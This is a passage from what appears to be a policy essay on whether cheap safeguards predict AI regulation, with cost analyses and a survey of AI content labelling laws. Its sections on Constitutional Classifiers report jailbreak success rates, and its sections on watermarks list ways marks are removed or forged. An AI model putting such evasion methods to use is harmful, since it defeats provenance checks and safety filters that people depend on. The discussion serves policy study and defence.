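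Using subsidies to make a fix cheaper may make a strict rule easier to pass, but the rule may still need to be just as strict. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the US economy to compare starting with subsidies and starting with penalties. To reach the same long-term emissions cuts, the subsidy-first strategy still needed penalties of similar size later.

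### Measurement and enforcement

A regulator can't enforce a limit on something it can't measure. In a 2026 essay, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI, describes two separate ways technology makes regulation possible, by improving measurement and by lowering costs.

One of his examples helps explain why rules on methane emissions from oil and gas stayed weak even though the emissions are often cheap to cut. The leaks were hard to see until infrared imaging made them measurable from space and satellites could trace them to particular operators. He credits these advances with leading the EU to set standards for imported fossil fuels that rely on satellite checks. Finding the leaks changed the politics, though repairs may have cost the same as before.

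Cars are another example. The chassis dynamometer, a test rig that simulates the resistance of the road while a car runs in place, let US regulators repeat the same fuel-economy test on different cars. This made national fuel-efficiency standards possible, even though the rig didn't make efficient engines cheaper to build.

AI regulators often lack an agreed measure of the harm they want to reduce, such as bias in automated decisions. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible with one another, so a system can pass one test and fail another. Colorado still passed a law in 2024 that requires developers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" against discrimination, with risk management programmes and impact assessments. The state later delayed the law's provisions until at least June 2026.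 Legislators can regulate without an agreed measure, but they tend to impose process duties instead of a numerical limit.

The same problem affects frontier models. According to Steinhardt, the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but without reproducible test suites, developers largely decide how to measure their own systems. Good tests can also be expensive even when the fix itself is cheap. METR, which evaluates AI systems, often spends months of staff time on a single suite.

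Cheap measurement could also make a rule unnecessary. Steinhardt hopes that once rigorous evaluation costs little, customers will demand it and developers will do it to limit their liability. If so, the cheapest safeguards might spread without any law, and the fact that few rules required them would look like evidence against the claim that a low cost makes regulation more likely. To test that claim fairly, researchers would have to check whether firms were already using a safeguard before treating the absence of a rule as neglect.

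### How an accident can offset high cost

A simple inequality shows how public attention and cost might interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model fitted to data. A rule passes when:

**salience × perceived benefit > compliance cost**

Salience is the weight legislators give to a problem. At a salience of 1, they count the whole benefit of a rule. Below 1, they discount the benefit because they are occupied with other problems, and above 1, public alarm leads them to count more than the whole benefit. For example, two rules might each have a perceived benefit of 10, while one costs 2 and the other costs 20.

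| Salience | Salience × benefit | Rule that costs 2 | Rule that costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (hardly anyone is paying attention) | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.5 (an ordinary year) | 5 | Passes | Fails |
| 1 (a prominent issue) | 10 | Passes | Fails |
| 2.5 (after a visible accident) | 25 | Passes | Passes |

The expensive rule fails until salience exceeds 2, while the cheap one passes once salience is a little over 0.2. A visible accident that raises salience can therefore have the same effect as a large fall in cost. The AI incidents of 2026 may have raised the salience of misalignment.

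An accident's effect on salience may not last. Suppose an accident raises salience to 3, and it then halves every six months. After about three and a half months it falls to 2, the minimum for the expensive rule. Legislators would have to pass that rule before then, which is quick for a major law. The cheap rule could wait, because ordinary salience is enough. The short window gives a mature fix a second advantage over an immature one, since nobody has to spend that time working out what to require.

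Legislators can also choose a weaker rule. Suppose they require only disclosure, with a perceived benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, instead of the rule that costs 20. At a salience of 0.5, the disclosure rule passes because its weighted benefit of 1.5 is more than its cost of 1. The inequality therefore predicts that risks with expensive fixes will often get weak rules early and stricter rules, if any, after an accident. European shipping followed a similar path, although without an accident: companies had to report their emissions years before they had to pay for them.

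The inequality adds up costs regardless of who bears them, though the German exemptions suggest that who bears them can decide the outcome. It also treats salience and cost as independent, but Cairney and Jones note that attention may shift to a problem partly because a well-developed solution already exists. A cheap fix would then raise the left side of the inequality as well as lower the right. Finally, the inequality suits democracies best, because a government that controls the media can censor news of an accident and so may face little pressure to act.

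### Rules that make fixes cheap

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year. Carmakers objected that they did not have the technology to meet the deadline. EPA eventually allowed an extra year, with weaker limits in the meantime, and manufacturers fitted most 1975 cars with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases but were then unproven in mass production. The law made the converters standard equipment, even though Congress postponed the full limits again and they were delayed by several years in total.

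Lawyers call such rules technology-forcing. The strict limit came before the device was affordable and mature. Someone who compared costs and rules in the 1980s would have found both in place, and might have wrongly concluded that the device made the limit possible.

Beyond cars, the Institute for Policy Integrity's *Defining “Adequately Demonstrated”* (2024) describes a long history of forward-looking EPA limits under section 111, the provision at issue in the dispute over carbon capture. Subsidies in one country can have a similar effect in another. Schmidt and Sewerin trace part of the growth of China's solar industry to German support for renewable power, which had helped create a supply chain and production equipment that Chinese manufacturers could then use. Similarly, a company that builds a labelling system to comply with EU law can use it elsewhere at little extra cost, which lowers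 the cost of a similar law in the next jurisdiction.

Rules meant to force new technology can also go wrong. According to research that Pahle and colleagues cite, California's air regulator overestimated advanced car technologies and underestimated conventional ones when it set vehicle standards. This made the programme too complex and weakened the signal of demand for zero-emission cars.

The 1970 law also had advantages that an AI law might lack. Regulators could measure what came out of an exhaust pipe, and engineers already had a candidate device to improve. There is still no agreed way to measure misalignment, so a legislature would have more success forcing improvements in something testable, such as how often a gene synthesis company catches a dangerous order.

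Some fixes became cheap because of the rules, which makes cost a weaker predictor of regulation. A simple correlation between cheap fixes and strict rules will therefore overstate the effect of cost, so cost estimates have to come from before the rule. Even those may be too late, because governments sometimes make a rule cheaper to obey before they adopt it. Linsenmeier and colleagues point out that a country that expects to adopt a carbon price has a reason to subsidise clean technology first.

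Early cost estimates are often wrong. Schmidt and Sewerin note that a prominent 2007 McKinsey report on abatement costs substantially overestimated the future cost of renewable energy and left out electric cars. Legislators act on what they expect a fix to cost, so a forecast that is too high, whether by mistake or because the firms that would have to pay exaggerated it, can delay a rule as much as a high actual cost would. The AI risks that look most expensive to reduce may be expensive partly because governments have so far demanded or paid for little work on reducing them.

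## Measuring what it costs to reduce an AI risk

Climate economists can rank ways of cutting emissions by price because they can measure every option in tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided. AI risks have no such common unit. A simple formula can still compare measures by their cost relative to the harm they avoid, and a measure with a smaller total cost can be more expensive on that basis. The result depends heavily on guesses about probability and harm, and on whether the cost includes the benefits people lose when a developer withholds a model.

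### The marginal abatement cost curve

A marginal abatement cost curve is a chart with one bar for each way of cutting emissions. The height of a bar is the cost of avoiding one tonne, and its width is the number of tonnes the measure could avoid. The bars run from the cheapest on the left to the most expensive on the right. A government that wants to cut 100 million tonnes can find 100 million on the bottom axis, and the height of the bar there is the cost of avoiding the last tonne.

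The consultancy McKinsey published the best-known marginal abatement cost curve for greenhouse gases in 2009. Some of its bars fall below zero, which means those measures should save more money than they cost. In *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Gillingham and Stock (2018) doubt most of these "free lunches" because they imply that firms or households have missed an easy saving. For example, engineering models often predict that home insulation will pay for itself, but in a randomised trial it cost more than it saved, at about $350 per tonne of CO2 avoided.

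Gillingham and Stock also collected cost estimates for policies from more than 50 articles. A selection shows how far they vary:

| Policy | Cost per tonne avoided, 2017 dollars |
|---|---|
| Reforestation | 1–10 |
| Clean Power Plan (US limits on power-station emissions) | 11 |
| Petrol tax | 18–47 |
| Wind power subsidies | 2–260 |
| Solar panel subsidies | 140–2,100 |
| Subsidies for battery electric cars | 350–640 |

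The solar estimates vary so much partly because some places get more sun, early programmes paid more for panels, and large arrays cost less per kilowatt than rooftop ones. A single cost figure for an AI safeguard would hide similar differences between firms and dates.

Governments had adopted or seriously considered every policy in the full list, yet most cost more than $46 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, the Obama administration's estimate of the damage a tonne does. So governments often choose expensive policies. Gillingham and Stock suggest several reasons, including costs that are hard to see, aims other than climate, and lobbying by businesses that a cheaper policy would hurt. This counts against a simple cost explanation, but less against the narrower claim about restrictions, because several of the most expensive policies are subsidies.

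### A formula for AI

For an AI risk, the equivalent of the cost per tonne is the cost of avoiding a dollar of expected harm:

**cost per dollar of harm avoided = (direct cost + value forgone) ÷ (probability × harm × share of risk removed)**

Direct cost includes staff, computing and fees. Value forgone is what people would have gained from uses that the measure prevents or delays. Expected harm is the probability of the harm times its size, or the average loss if nobody acts. If a measure costs less than $1 per dollar of expected harm avoided, it avoids more harm than it costs.

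Two invented measures, neither of which gives up any benefits, show how the formula works.

| | Label | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | $1m | $20m |
| Expected harm without it | $50m | $1bn |
| Share of risk removed | 5% | 10% |
| Harm avoided | $2.5m | $100m |
| Cost per dollar of harm avoided | $0.40 | $0.20 |

The label costs much less in total than the safeguard, but twice as much for each dollar of harm it avoids. "Cheap" can therefore mean either a low total cost or good value, and the two may have different political effects. Firms would resist the safeguard harder because its total cost is higher. A legislature that cared only about value would require the safeguard first, while one that gave in to lobbying would start with the label. A test of whether cost predicts regulation should record both figures.

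The ranking can also reverse if the estimated chance of disaster is wrong. Suppose the $1bn of expected harm that the safeguard addresses comes from a 1% chance of a $100bn disaster. If the true chance is 0.1%, the safeguard avoids only $10m of harm and costs $2 per dollar avoided. If it is 10%, the cost falls to two cents. Below 0.5%, the safeguard is worse value than the label. For a disaster that has never happened, legislators have no accident record from which to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.5%.

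It is also hard to judge whether a measure is worth its cost when the harm is very large. If the harm is human extinction, almost any dollar value someone puts on it will make almost any measure look cheap, so the judgment depends on that valuation and hardly at all on the measure.

The cost of reducing a risk with a given measure also depends on which measures are already in place. Suppose two filters each stop half of all attacks, and their failures are unrelated. The first removes 50% of the risk, and the second removes half of the remainder, or 25% of the original risk. If the filters have the same price, the second costs twice as much per dollar of harm avoided. If both miss the same attacks, adding the second doesn't reduce the risk further.

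### Why there is no tonne of AI risk

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a power station or a cement kiln. Economists convert methane and other gases into the same unit, although the conversion is approximate because the gases stay in the air for different lengths of time. A common unit lets a government set a single target and meet it with the cheapest cuts available. The government can reasonably leave cement until later, because cutting a tonne from electricity prevents the same damage.

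Reducing one AI risk cannot offset another in this way. Stopping a fabricated video from deceiving voters does not make a biological weapon less likely. The formula expresses both harms in dollars, but a regulator can't measure expected harm the way it measures emissions from a chimney. And if one of the harms is irreversible, reducing other harms can't make up for it. Researchers could at most draw a separate curve for each risk.

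AI risks are separate problems, which removes one good reason for starting with the cheapest measures. A government that regulates power stations before cement plants has made progress on a problem that both contribute to, but requiring labels makes no progress on misalignment. If governments do regulate AI risks in order of cost, efficiency is a poor explanation, and weaker opposition or more readily available solutions are better ones.

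The cheapest way to reduce an AI risk may not involve the AI model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain from a developer creating a capability, to users gaining access to it, to harmful use, initial harm and wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to sensitive files. The developer could restrict the model, but the company could also train its staff to spot such emails or let fewer people open the files.

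They call these later measures adaptation, by analogy with climate adaptation such as flood defences. Adaptation makes it harder to sort AI risks into those that are cheap to reduce and those that are costly. Misuse of open-weight models looks expensive to reduce if the only option is to withhold the weights. It may look cheaper if someone else, such as a gene synthesis company, can block the harm later.

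### Abstention and the benefits it gives up

Abstention is technically simple, and Bernardi and colleagues include it among the options for managing risk. Its direct cost is close to zero and may be negative, since skipping a training run saves electricity.

The cost of reducing an AI risk is the value of the benefits people lose. A model with less knowledge of virology may be less useful to a terrorist, but also to students and to scientists who fight disease. Bernardi and colleagues call this the use-misuse tradeoff. A ban on releasing model weights would also give up benefits, including faster innovation, less concentrated markets and more scrutiny by outsiders. Bernardi and colleagues don't estimate the monetary value of any of these benefits.

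The prediction relies on sorting risks by the cost of reducing them, and leaving out the value forgone would reverse that order. The ratings below are provisional, and they describe the total burden of each measure, not the burden per unit of risk removed.

| Measure | Direct cost only | Value forgone included |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI content | Low | Low |
| Checking customers' identities | Low to moderate | Moderate if the checks put off legitimate users |
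| Not training or deploying a frontier model | Near zero | High |
| Not releasing a model's weights | Near zero | High |

If only direct costs count, every AI risk has a cheap and mature countermeasure, and the cost explanation would predict early bans on frontier models. Misalignment and open-weight misuse become the expensive cases only if the value forgone also counts. The classification therefore depends on forgone value, which is hard to estimate.

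Who bears the cost also matters. Suppose a model would bring society $3bn of benefits and $1bn of expected harm, so that withholding it costs society $3 for each dollar of harm avoided. If rivals would soon supply nine-tenths of those benefits and harms, withholding the model costs society only $300m and avoids $100m of harm, which is still $3 per dollar. But the developer loses all the revenue the model would have earned. If that is $500m, the developer gives up $5 for each dollar of harm avoided. A developer willing to abstain therefore has a strong reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals.

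A single firm that abstains also removes less risk as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

Abstention can be temporary. A laboratory that pauses training delays the benefits and permanently loses only some of them, so a short pause costs much less than a permanent ban. A short pause also removes less risk, unless someone uses the time to develop a better safeguard.

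### What experts have rated, and what they have not

The formula requires estimates of how much risk each measure removes. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts a related question about 27 measures. They invited 303 people and received 76 complete responses (25%). The panel covered AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

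Each expert said how strongly they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harm to public health and safety (including from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), and harmful bias. They could instead mark a measure "not feasible" if the science or technology was too immature to carry it out robustly. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks.

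| Measure | Agreed it would be effective | Considered it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Assessing risks before deployment | 70–86% | 99% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 62–87% | 98% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 98% |
| Red lines that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% | 97% |
| "Unlearning" dangerous capabilities | Relatively low | 92% |
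| Customer verification | Relatively low | 91% |

Customer verification drew the most doubts about feasibility, which is surprising for a method that banks have used for years, but the difference is tiny. About seven of the 76 people (9 per cent) had doubts about it, and about six had doubts about unlearning. The question also concerned access to AI models, so the answers provide little evidence about checks on people who order DNA.

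The red lines are the measure closest to abstention, because a breach would force a company to stop development or deployment. Nearly everyone considered them feasible. That makes sense if "feasible" means technically possible, but that definition leaves out the value of what the company would have to stop.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully consider costs. They also told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that firms carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it, which removes most of the practical difficulties. Only about six of the 76 participants worked in industry, where people are most likely to know what a safeguard costs. The survey also doesn't establish how to sort the four risks in this comparison, because its 27 measures did not include content labelling and the survey's own four risks did not include misalignment.

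*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) is a later catalogue that covers many more measures but doesn't add prices. It lists 831 measures extracted from 13 documents, including the Uuk survey, and gives each an identifier, a name and a description. An earlier web version by the MIT AI Risk Initiative (2025) notes that many of the measures were described without specifying which risk they were meant to reduce. Without that information, nobody can work out the denominator of the formula. The web version also notes that the documents rarely mentioned ways to align models with human goals, so the catalogue has few entries on alignment, where the cost explanation most needs evidence.

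### A safeguard whose cost fell

Published cost figures from two dates are available for one safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed these classifiers to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are AI systems that read the conversation and block harmful content. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

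Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system for blocking attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. An early prototype blocked them well, but it used a lot of computing and refused too many harmless requests. The paper reports that an improved version increased computing use by 23.7% and, in automated tests, cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the improved version's computing use and refusals still made it less practical to deploy.

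The older system checked a user's request and the model's answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a single classifier that read the two together, which took about 50% more compute. They then reduced the compute in two stages. First, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. Later, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model already produces while it writes its answer. The final system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier.

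Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the resulting overhead would be about 1% on the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, an earlier model. The two accounts roughly agree, since 23.7% increased by half is about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%. For a company that spends $100m a year running a model, the safeguard's computing bill would fall from about $24m to about $1m.

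The value lost by refusing harmless queries also fell. The first version increased these refusals by 0.38 percentage points, though Anthropic could not distinguish this from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use. It also resisted attacks better in tests, where attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design.

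These figures come from the company that built the system, and they leave out the cost of research and testing. They also apply to only some of the four risks. The classifiers reduce customers' misuse of models that a company runs on its own servers, so they could replace or supplement identity checks. They do little against misuse of open-weight models, because users can remove the classifiers, and they aren't designed to detect misaligned models. Still, a fall from 24% to 1% in about a year means that a cost estimate for an AI safeguard can go out of date before a legislature finishes debating the safeguard.

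### Why a cheaper safeguard may not mean less risk

The attacks changed while the safeguard got cheaper. Anthropic says that attackers found new weaknesses as models became more capable, and that further testing showed the first classifiers were vulnerable to two broad types of attack. So part of the spending on the new system went toward restoring protection that the old one had lost.

More capable models can also do more damage when a safeguard fails. The hypothetical $20m safeguard above removed 10% of a $1bn expected harm, at a cost of $0.20 per dollar of harm avoided. If a new generation of models doubles the expected harm to $2bn, and new attacks reduce the share removed to 4%, the safeguard avoids $80m at a cost of $0.25 per dollar. That is almost as good value as before, but the remaining expected harm has grown from $900m to $1.92bn.

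A regulator who looked only at the cost ratio would miss that an AI safeguard can become less effective over time. This is less of a problem in climate policy, because a wind turbine that avoided 1,000 tonnes of emissions last year will avoid about the same next year if the grid around it hasn't changed. A rule that names a particular AI safeguard may become inadequate while firms still comply with it. A limit on the remaining risk would last longer, if regulators could measure that risk.

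### Static and dynamic cost

Gillingham and Stock distinguish between static and dynamic cost. Static cost is what a project costs over its own life, ignoring any effect on other projects. Dynamic cost also counts how spending now changes the price of later emissions cuts. A project with a high static cost can therefore have a low dynamic cost if it makes later cuts cheaper.

Solar panels are their main example. Subsidies in Germany and Spain cost roughly $570 to $1,490 for each tonne avoided, far more than the estimated damage from a tonne. But the subsidies helped bring down the price of panels, which fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2015. Electric cars may show a further effect, because each additional car makes a charging station more profitable, and each charging station makes the next car more convenient to own.

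The later savings are not guaranteed. Nuclear power received large research subsidies in the United States, yet its construction costs rose. Sealing leaks in gas pipes will probably cost about the same in a few years as it does now, because the work involves digging up roads and replacing pipes.

Some AI safeguards seem likely to become cheaper, as solar panels did. Once researchers publish a way to screen conversations with less computation, other developers can copy it without repeating the work. Before Anthropic built its cheaper system, a post on its alignment blog reported that reusing a model's own calculations could match a separate classifier with an overhead of about 25%. Labels may benefit from a network effect, as charging stations do, because a machine-readable mark is more useful when more platforms can read it.

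The cost of reducing misalignment is harder to predict. Research on misalignment has a high static cost because much of the work may lead nowhere, but every developer could adopt a successful method. The cost could also rise over time, as it did for nuclear power, if each generation of models needs more elaborate checks than the last. Abstention brings few savings over time, because withholding one model doesn't make it cheaper to withhold the next, and the value forgone may rise as models become more useful.

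### When to start with the most expensive option

Falling prices are one reason to begin with an expensive measure. *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) gives another, which is that some transitions take a long time and cost more if rushed. This reason applies even if the technology never improves.

In their model, a planner decides each year how much to invest in clean equipment while keeping total emissions within a fixed budget. The equipment wears out slowly over several years. Doubling the pace of investment more than doubles its cost, because skilled workers and suitable factories are scarce. For example, insulating every building in a country in three months would cost far more than doing it over three decades.

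Suppose a year's work in either sector costs the square of the number of units completed. Industry needs ten units over ten years and buildings need two. Doing all the industrial work in one year would cost 100, while doing one unit a year would cost 10 in total. If both sectors work at a steady pace, industry completes one unit a year and buildings a fifth of a unit, so the last bit of industrial work each year costs five times as much per unit as the last bit of work on buildings. Even so, the planner shouldn't finish the buildings first and leave industry until later, because industry would still need all ten units.

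Using IPCC data on the costs and potential of emission cuts, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues find that a $25 cut in industry can be preferable to a $15 cut in buildings. In their model, the best plan is to spend $300 billion in the first year and cut emissions by less than one billion tonnes. Under a conventional abatement curve, the best plan is to spend $100 billion that year and cut 12 billion tonnes, about 40% of global emissions. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics site, they explain that the curves leave out time, so the conventional model in effect assumes that 80% of buildings are insulated overnight.

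This argument may fit AI even better than climate, because progress on reducing one AI risk does not count towards reducing another. Misalignment researchers are also scarce. If dangerous systems arrive in five years, a government that waits four years to fund the research will have to compete for the few people who already know the field.

The assumption that investments are long-lasting applies less well to AI. Clean equipment keeps working for decades, but a safeguard built for one generation of AI models may be obsolete after the next. In the economic model, this is rapid depreciation, which weakens the case for investing early. Trained researchers and independent testing organisations should last longer than any particular filter, so they are better early investments.

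The argument also concerns when to spend, and a government can spend without regulating. It could fund misalignment research years before it imposes a strict rule on developers, as Germany paid for solar panels long before they were cheap. Weak early obligations would then be compatible with good planning, but a government that neither funded the research nor regulated the risk could not use this defence.

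## Labelling of AI-generated content

Labelling costs AI companies little, and by December 2026 the EU and China had both made it compulsory, as we would expect if low cost makes regulation more likely. But the technology is less mature than its reputation suggests. Each kind of mark can fail in a known way, and people who set out to deceive can use tools that add no mark. Labelling may therefore cost a lot relative to the harm it prevents, even though its total cost is low.

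The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls machine-readable labelling "marking" to distinguish it from visible labels. EU law makes providers, who put AI systems on the market, responsible for marking, and deployers, who use those systems professionally, responsible for visible labels.

### Signed metadata

To attach signed metadata to a picture, an image generator writes a short statement that AI made the picture. It then calculates a hash of the picture, a string of characters that changes if even one pixel changes, and signs the statement and the hash with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature against the provider's public certificate. The check fails if someone has changed the picture or the statement.

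The main standard for labelling AI-generated content is C2PA, which a group of technology and media companies developed. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the EU code of practice's requirements for signed metadata, although the code doesn't name C2PA.

Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to remove. Cuatrecasas notes that it can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads a file, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. A picture that has lost its metadata looks the same as one that never had any, so a missing signature doesn't show where the picture came from. Another problem is that users may be able to extract the signing key when a model runs on their own computer.

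### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, slightly alters an image's pixels or a recording's frequencies. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), these marks can survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots.

Plain text has no pixels and can't carry metadata, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking from candidates with different probabilities. In a simple text watermark, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the candidates into two groups, then makes the tokens in one group slightly more likely to be picked. The split looks random to anyone without the key. A detector with the key repeats the split for each token and counts how many came from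 the favoured group.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the favoured group supplies half the tokens in ordinary text and 60% in watermarked text. This difference is easier to distinguish from chance in a longer text.

| Length of text | Favoured tokens in ordinary text | Favoured tokens in watermarked text | Chance that ordinary text reaches the higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 25 | 30 | 10% |
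| 200 tokens | 100 | 120 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 500 | 600 | Less than one in a billion |

The EU code requires watermarks only in text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words), and allows for them to be less reliable in free-form text than in very long text.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the best-known trial of a text watermark. Google DeepMind's system, SynthID-Text, draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament between them, with a secret key deciding each match. Google used it for a random share of requests to its Gemini chatbot and compared users' ratings across nearly 20 million responses. Between marked and unmarked text, the thumbs-up rate differed by about 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by about 0.02%, which chance could explain. The live trial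 is good evidence that watermarking doesn't make a chatbot's answers noticeably worse, but it did not test whether the mark survives an attempt to remove it.

### How watermarks fail

Infostart describes three ways to erase a text watermark: rewriting some of the sentences, translating the text into another language and back, or running it through an open model on one's own computer. In the example above, if a rewrite destroys half the pattern, a 200-token passage will contain about 110 favoured tokens instead of 120. About 9% of ordinary passages reach 110 by chance, so a teacher who treated that count as proof would accuse about 90 of every 1,000 honest students.

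Watermarks are harder to remove from longer texts. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, asked people to paraphrase watermarked text thoroughly. Their detector could still find the watermark, but it needed 800 tokens on average, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Many essays would be long enough for it to detect the watermark, but few social media posts would be.

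Image watermarks are also vulnerable to deliberate attack. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner present a program that removes marks without access to the detector or knowledge of how the mark works. It reduced the detection rate of even the most resistant scheme they tested to 43%. An attacker can also copy a mark onto genuine footage to make it look fake.

The most basic weakness is that some tools never add a mark. Better watermarks would not solve this, because a person who runs an open-weight model at home can skip the watermarking step, even if the developer included one.

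The EU's code of practice, which six independent experts drafted, acknowledges most of these limits. It says no single technique is good enough for most content, so it requires both kinds of mark for images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. It also says forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, is too immature to meet the legal standard.

### What marking costs a provider

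Adding a mark to AI-generated content costs providers little. Signing a file takes one short calculation. SynthID-Text changes only how the model picks its words, so a provider doesn't have to retrain the model, and the detector works without running the language model.

Providers that sign the code also take on continuing costs. They have to offer a free detector, with unlimited use for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. If they replace a detector, the new one must still recognise older marks. They have to test their marks against common edits and plausible attacks, and document the results. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users of its detector if the detector is expensive to run. Any provider can buy marking and detection from another company.

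The law limits what providers have to spend. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of "the costs of implementation". According to Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*, assessments of a company's compliance take these costs into account.

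The code also became less demanding in some respects during drafting. SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026) describes the March draft as simplified to reduce the compliance burden. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the separate requirement for a publicly readable watermark, although it tightened the rules on making different providers' detectors work together. Marking is therefore cheap partly because legislators and drafters kept the requirement cheap, so its low cost is weaker evidence that low cost led to the rule.

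By 18 November 2026 the European Commission listed 266 signatories to the code, 103 of them for the section on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney or DeepSeek. About half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies, which suggests that the cost is bearable. However, the count can include companies that sell marking and detection tools, which have a commercial reason to support the code.

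### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 contains four transparency duties. One covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. The other three concern synthetic content or chatbots, and the table summarises them, with deepfakes and text in separate rows.

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | It is already obvious |
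| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing, translations, source code, short outputs |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes | Tell the audience that AI made or altered them | Lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work |
| Deployers who publish AI text on matters of public interest | Tell the audience that AI wrote or altered it | A person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

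These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), generators on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking their output. The amending law that granted this extension also postponed the Act's high-risk duties and banned AI-generated intimate imagery of people who haven't consented.

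The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could therefore be fined up to EUR 300 million. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts, so the limit for one with a turnover of EUR 2 million is EUR 60,000. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the others.

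The code of practice dates from 10 June 2026. In an opinion of 8 July, the Commission found that it adequately covers the marking and labelling duties, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Mondaq quotes the opinion's caveat that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". But the law firm Reed Smith says authorities may reduce a fine for a company that followed the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way, and it may receive more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

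IPTC observes that fact-checkers still have to upload an image to each provider's system separately to find out whether that provider's tool made it. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signpost in the file that shows which detector to use.

The law exempts some of the people most likely to deceive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt individuals who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity from the labelling duty. The provider of the tool still has to mark the output, but that only helps if the mark survives. Online platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duty under Article 50 either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks. According to the guidelines,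 Article 50 covers open-source AI systems but not open-source models, so a company that publishes the weights of an image generator may have no marking duty, while a company that builds an app on those weights does.

### China, California and South Korea

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, ahead of the EU's labelling rules. They require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Unlike the EU's rules, they also require platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels and warn users about content that is, or appears to be, synthetic.

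California's AI Transparency Act became law in 2024, the same year the governor vetoed a broader bill on frontier models. Providers with more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. The act does not cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply, and added duties for large platforms from January 2027.

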